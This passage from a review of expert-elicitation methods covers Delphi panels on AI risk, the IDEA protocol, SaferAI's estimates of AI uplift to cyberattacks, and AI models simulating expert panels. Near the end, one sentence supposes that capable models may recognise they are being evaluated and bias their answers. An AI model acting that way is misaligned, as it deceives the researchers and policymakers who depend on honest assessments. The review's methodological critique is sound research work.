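Experts rated only the risks they knew, so the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a risk may know it best, but they may also have chosen the field because it worried them. Small panels are also sensitive to a few answers. Environmental harm was one of the five risks still rated above 10 per cent with mitigations, at 12 per cent. If all 34 specialists answered and two lowered their estimates from 50 to 5 per cent, that average would fall to just over 9.

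One question avoids this problem because all the experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6 each). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so even the leading concern received only about twice the share expected by chance. Competitive dynamics and false information were not in the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

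These choices are a better guide to relative priorities, because the same people considered every risk. They measure concern, though, and many people were judging risks outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists, which makes the case for prioritising them stronger than either list would alone.

The study applied its consensus rule to vulnerability and responsibility but not to severity, so the 10 per cent figures are averages rather than points of agreement. The paper states the rule in different ways. In the methods section, at least 90 per cent of ratings must be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent must be exactly on it. In the supplement, the second threshold is more than 50 per cent, and some chart captions give only the first condition. Hung and colleagues put the second threshold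 at 60 per cent or more.

The choice of consensus rule can decide whether an item passes, as with the forty ratings of a safeguard in the previous section, and it may also shape one of the study's findings. Saeri and colleagues report consensus on 81 per cent of the vulnerability items with a median of 5 but only 14 per cent of those rated "moderately vulnerable", and conclude that experts agree most at the extremes. An item with a median of 5 on a five-point scale automatically meets the 50 per cent condition, because more than half its ratings must be 5. An item with a median of 3 does not automatically meet that condition, but it can meet the other more easily, since ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all fall within one point of the median.

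Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how much ratings changed between rounds. In comments, some panellists described changing their minds, including one who raised a rating of governance bodies' responsibility after further thought, but the comments are not enough to tell how common this was. The team also pre-filled later questionnaires with each person's earlier answers. This saved panellists time but made leaving an answer unchanged the easiest choice, so stable ratings would be weak evidence of settled views. If the team's published data include each round, other researchers could calculate the changes and compare the 58 people who left with those who stayed.

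### Panels that did not converge

A Delphi study can also fail to produce priorities. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, ran a three-stage study to find agreement on the most pressing ethical and human rights issues and the best responses to them. The experts agreed somewhat on the issues but very little on the responses. They rated broad responses highest, including education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice. They did not rate regulation and legislation among the most promising.

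Stahl and colleagues conclude that the debate needs a different framing, because "AI" covers too many technologies and uses for a panel to settle on clear priorities. That breadth alone may explain the result, since experts choosing remedies for everything from biased software to changes in warfare are likely to favour measures that suit almost any problem and that few people oppose. Studying one problem at a time could test this. The result also predates ChatGPT, since the journal received the paper in September 2021.

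In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi on how the European Union (EU) should govern AI, without seeking agreement among the panellists (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts, and 29 took part. Of these, 22 answered the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. The second questionnaire asked mostly new questions, and panellists saw only general findings from the first. The researchers chose this design because they had a large volume of answers, wanted to move on to concrete policies and wanted new panellists.

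These reasons make sense for collecting a range of views. But nobody rated the same items again after seeing the group's detailed answers, so the study is closer to two linked one-round surveys than to a Delphi study. It can show what the experts thought, but not whether they would still have disagreed after exchanging arguments.

The most useful finding is the gap between what respondents considered desirable and what they considered likely, which they were asked about separately. Eighty-six per cent thought strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable or very desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it was likely or very likely. There was a similar gap for new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, though respondents put citizen participation last when they had to rank their priorities.

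Respondents also put enforcement ahead of legal design. When asked what would keep EU rules effective as AI changes, 84 per cent rated sufficient resources for the authorities as important or very important. Only half gave that rating to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Four fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, but the panel had only two industry members in the first round and one in the second. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the results towards formal regulation.

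The researchers found more consensus than they had expected, perhaps partly because of how they defined it. They added together the two most popular neighbouring answers on a five-point scale and called a total above 80 per cent high consensus. When asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" and 41 per cent were neutral. The combined 82 per cent qualified as high consensus, although half of it was neutral answers.

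### What one-round surveys leave out

Other researchers have asked experts about safeguards in a single round. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts about what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements in the survey. This was early evidence of wide support for measures such as outside audits, but regulators can't decide where to start from agreement with every statement.

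In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures against large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. Incident reporting, pre-release risk assessments and independent pre-release audits stood out. A second round could have asked what would make each measure effective, for example whether a bad audit result should block a model's release.

The largest of the three surveys was about thresholds, the predefined points at which an AI system needs extra scrutiny or safeguards. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to give their views on 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of organisation should set the thresholds together, that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They disagreed about how many levels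 there should be and how to justify each one.

Participants can drop out of a survey even when it has only one round. About 160 experts answered each of the first statements, but only about 113 answered the last ones, and 116 completed the survey. The results for the last statements therefore come from a smaller and perhaps more committed group.

Participants also disagreed about thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Supporters said compute is easy to measure and verify, while critics said developers could game such a threshold and that it could soon become ineffective. These arguments are compatible, and experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. In a second round, the panel could have read both arguments and rated a narrower proposal, such as using compute only to decide which models need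 closer testing. The new ratings would have shown whether the experts disagreed about compute itself or about the purpose of a threshold.

Another round could also have filled a gap in the questionnaire. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are. Some participants questioned this in their comments. In a second round, the researchers could have put that doubt to the whole panel as a new statement and reported how many experts shared it.

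## Forecasting AI harms with human and language-model panels

Forecasts offer the best test of whether Delphi panels are accurate as well as in agreement because, unlike rankings of AI risks, they can be checked against what happened. The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* mostly favoured Delphi groups, but the typical laboratory version differed from the original method in important ways, and experimenters often had little control over panellists' expertise or the kind of feedback they saw. These experiments therefore don't show how accurately specialists can forecast a technology decades ahead.

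### What the 1964 panels expected

Gordon and Helmer's RAND study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), began by asking six panels for possible developments up to fifty years ahead. That period has passed, so its forecasts can now be checked. Of the 82 people who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

The automation panel's list of likely developments has held up well. It included automated interpretation of medical symptoms, cars with autopilots, and office automation that would displace a quarter of the workforce. It also included a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test printed in English, with diagrams. Today's language models can read and answer such questions.

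The dates were less reliable. The science panel's median date for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and it expected automated translation no later than that, but fluent machine translation took until the 2010s. In a short RAND retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) credits the panels with foreseeing artificial organs and oral contraception. The population forecast was about 80 years out, since the panel expected 8 billion people by 2100 and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman's examples are a selection, so they don't give a success rate.

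Convergence can mean little, as one item shows. The science panel estimated when people would widely accept drugs that change personality. Its median date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the middle half of the answers narrowed from a span of 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question during the study and the panel's membership had changed, so they could not tell how much of the movement came from the exchange of reasons.

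Other forecasts remain hard to judge even after the date has passed. The war panel's median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years. No such war occurred, but that outcome is compatible with a probability of 1, 10 or 30 per cent. Many forecasts are needed to judge a panel's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated panel gives a hundred different events a 10 per cent chance each, about ten should happen. The MIT panel's probabilities of AI catastrophe have no such track record.

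### The IDEA protocol

Researchers who want numerical estimates from a panel often use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) gives instructions written for conservation scientists, but teams in other fields use them too.

Experts first investigate the question and privately give an initial estimate. They then see how their answers compare with the others' and discuss the differences with a facilitator. The discussion is meant to expose different readings of the question and to share evidence, not to produce consensus. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the team combines the second estimates mathematically.

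For quantities, the protocol uses a four-part question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your limits?

The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Hemming and colleagues drop the confidence question when asking for the probability of a single event, since few people can say how sure they are of their own degree of belief. The four-part version still suits frequencies, such as a success rate across many attacks.

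Suppose an expert estimates such a rate, with limits of 20 and 50 per cent, a best guess of 30 per cent and 60 per cent confidence. Others will have chosen different confidence levels, so the team converts every range to the same level, for example 80 per cent. A simple way is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60:

- Lower limit: 30 − (30 − 20) × 80/60 = 16.7
- Upper limit: 30 + (50 − 30) × 80/60 = 56.7

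The 80 per cent range is therefore about 17 to 57 per cent. This calculation is only a convention. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the multiplier would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range would be about 15 to 60 per cent. Ranges near 0 or 100 per cent can also extend past those limits, and the team then has to cut them off.

The choice of average also affects the result. If five experts' final estimates of an attack's chance of success are 28, 30, 35, 45 and 62 per cent, the mean is 40 per cent and the median 35. A few high estimates can pull up the mean, as they may have done in the MIT study. For expected losses, though, the mean is usually better because it takes account of the chance that the highest estimate is right. If each expert is equally likely to be right and a successful attack costs $10 million, the expected loss per attempt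 is $4 million, whereas using the median would give $3.5 million.

### Estimating how much AI helps attackers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used the protocol to estimate uplift, which is how much access to an AI system increases an attacker's chance of success or the resulting harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), a pilot study, asked experts about one step of a cyberattack, the creation of malware by a criminal group. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25 per cent of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters.

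The experts then considered five levels of AI capability. At each level, they saw the hardest exercise an imagined model could solve in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises used to test AI. The fastest human teams had needed seven minutes for the easiest of these five exercises and five and a half hours for the hardest.

Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded two for misreading the question, so the estimates for the harder exercises come from five people. The experts put the chance of success at 30 to 35 per cent with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65 per cent with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. These figures assume that the criminals have already broken into the company's systems and can use the model's full capabilities, so they are not the probability that a whole attack would succeed.

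The experts worked in two groups, which drew opposite conclusions from the same material. Group A thought that a model that could solve difficult exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that isolated exercises had little in common with the messier work of a real attack. The table shows the estimates for an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours.

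| Expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, first expert | 55% | 60% |
| Group A, second expert | 40% | 55% |
| Group A, third expert | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, first expert | 35% | 33% |
| Group B, second expert | 32% | 33% |

Discussion reduced disagreement within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points. The overall mean is 48 per cent, which was not close to anyone's estimate. If SaferAI had run only one group, it could have reported close agreement on either 58 or 33 per cent. With so few people, the wider gap may be due to chance, but it is a good reason to run two groups separately when enough experts are available.

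The pilot also gave experts only 15 minutes per exercise, including five for discussion. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. The 25 per cent starting figure may have held estimates down. Hemming and colleagues advise teams to withhold background information until after the first estimate so that experts don't anchor on it, but an estimate of uplift needs a shared baseline.

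### From one step to a whole attack

In December, SaferAI published a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected annual loss by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. If AI raised each factor by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high.

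Nine of the 43 experts approached estimated the factors for the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, one of the nine models. They gave two rounds of estimates, with an online discussion in between. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with limits, a confidence level and reasons.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. They may have disagreed less about probabilities partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. The total loss is calculated by multiplying the quantities and probabilities together, so it is much less certain than it might seem from the probabilities alone.

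Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Software could flag such answers before the discussion so that the expert could correct or defend them.

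In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The figures are also for an earlier generation of AI. The best AI systems solved 12.5 per cent of Cybench in May 2024, about 20 per cent in early 2025 and 55 to 60 per cent that autumn, and they have improved greatly since. The results for an AI that can solve every task in the benchmarks are probably more relevant now, and those losses were significantly higher than the losses for the late-2025 systems.

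### How language-model panels work

Nine experts could not supply the thousands of estimates that all nine models needed, so SaferAI used a language-model panel, in which AI models play the experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asked for estimates from each. A human expert looked through the results for implausible values. Early trials suggested that a second round made little difference, so the simulated experts answered only once, which means this part of the work was not a Delphi study.

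*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) develops a version of the method in which five AI personas go through the usual Delphi rounds and another AI writes the feedback. Its main attraction is that researchers can rerun it whenever the evidence changes, whereas a Delphi study with people can take months.

To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from two leading models correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the mean of the other scores. The panels answered in a single round, so the results don't show whether feedback helps.

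The panels' accuracy fell sharply when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, which shows that the panels were using real knowledge. But one of the highest correlations is partly due to the test's mix of easy and hard tasks. On BountyBench, which covers finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, the panels' correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the full set but 0.71 within a single type of task. Predicting the average for each type gave a correlation of 0.79.

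Estimating a missing score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating the harm from a future system. On another benchmark, CyberGym, the largest error came when the agent whose score was hidden was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the situation that forecasts of AI risk usually concern.

The simulated experts judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals, because the panellists gave no confidence level for them. Adding the fourth IDEA question, which asks for that level, would let researchers check how far the panellists' confidence was justified.

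Giving a model personas from different professions adds less variety to a panel than using different models. In a rerun of SaferAI's ransomware study, forecasts from different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and feedback cut this to 0.5. Forecasts from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. A panel built on one model can therefore look almost unanimous even though another model would give a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models rather than by the final spread.

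### Agreement with experts is not accuracy

Researchers often judge language-model panels by how closely they match human ones. In SaferAI's December study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human figures on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the resulting estimates of total loss could be less than a tenth of the human ones. Nobody knows which panel was more accurate. Murray and colleagues think the simulated panel may have underestimated the risk, but the human experts could equally have overestimated it.

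The March pilot had two human groups. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated it, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed by almost 17. The AI panel's estimates were therefore close to one expert group's and far from the other's. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of accuracy, since a model trained on the reports that experts read may also have learned their mistakes.

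Disagreement can still be useful when it leads researchers to a badly worded question. In the ransomware rerun, both AI panels gave surprisingly low estimates of the ransom per attack. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this in the written reasoning, clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1's answers were then within 6 per cent of the human median at every level of AI capability.

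This correction was sensible and far easier than reconvening nine experts. But the researchers looked for an error because the AI panels disagreed with the human experts. A team that rewrites questions only in such cases will make the two kinds of panel agree more over time, even if neither becomes more accurate. Inspecting the reasoning for every question, including those on which the panels agree, would be safer. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's December study, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

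A test on real events avoids some of these difficulties. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, gave 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to 50 experts simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended. The simulated experts saw summaries of one another's answers for up to five rounds, and their combined forecasts were better calibrated than those of Metaculus users, even though those users had more recent information.

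But good calibration can come from caution. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 40 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the likely events from the unlikely ones. The simulated panel did give less extreme probabilities than Metaculus. Its method of averaging was also odd for a Delphi study. It gave most weight to the experts whose answers changed least between rounds, so experts could gain weight by ignoring good arguments.

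Barrett and colleagues wanted the estimates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They calculated that, to be 95 per cent confident in a small argument with seven independent parts, a developer would need 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. At 98 per cent each, confidence in the whole argument would be about 87 per cent. A test on 100 general questions can't show that a panel can distinguish 98 per cent from 99.3 per cent.

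Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about simulated panels in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Some participants doubted the method, but there was also strong interest in testing it, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. The report, whose authors include several SaferAI researchers, treats calibration against real outcomes as an unsolved problem.

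Simulated panels raise a concern that human panels don't, because the models making the estimates belong to the same family of technology as the systems under assessment. More capable models may recognise that they are being evaluated and give biased answers. Using models from several developers would guard against one model's quirks, but not against a bias common to all of them. Policymakers may give less weight to a simulated panel than to human experts, even if it forecasts better. Jackson and colleagues favour combining AI estimates with human oversight.

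Public forecasting tests for AI don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for forecasting AI harms. Researchers could start with cybersecurity questions that resolve within months, such as how many companies will report ransomware attacks in the next quarter. They could put the same questions to human and simulated panels and score both against the results.
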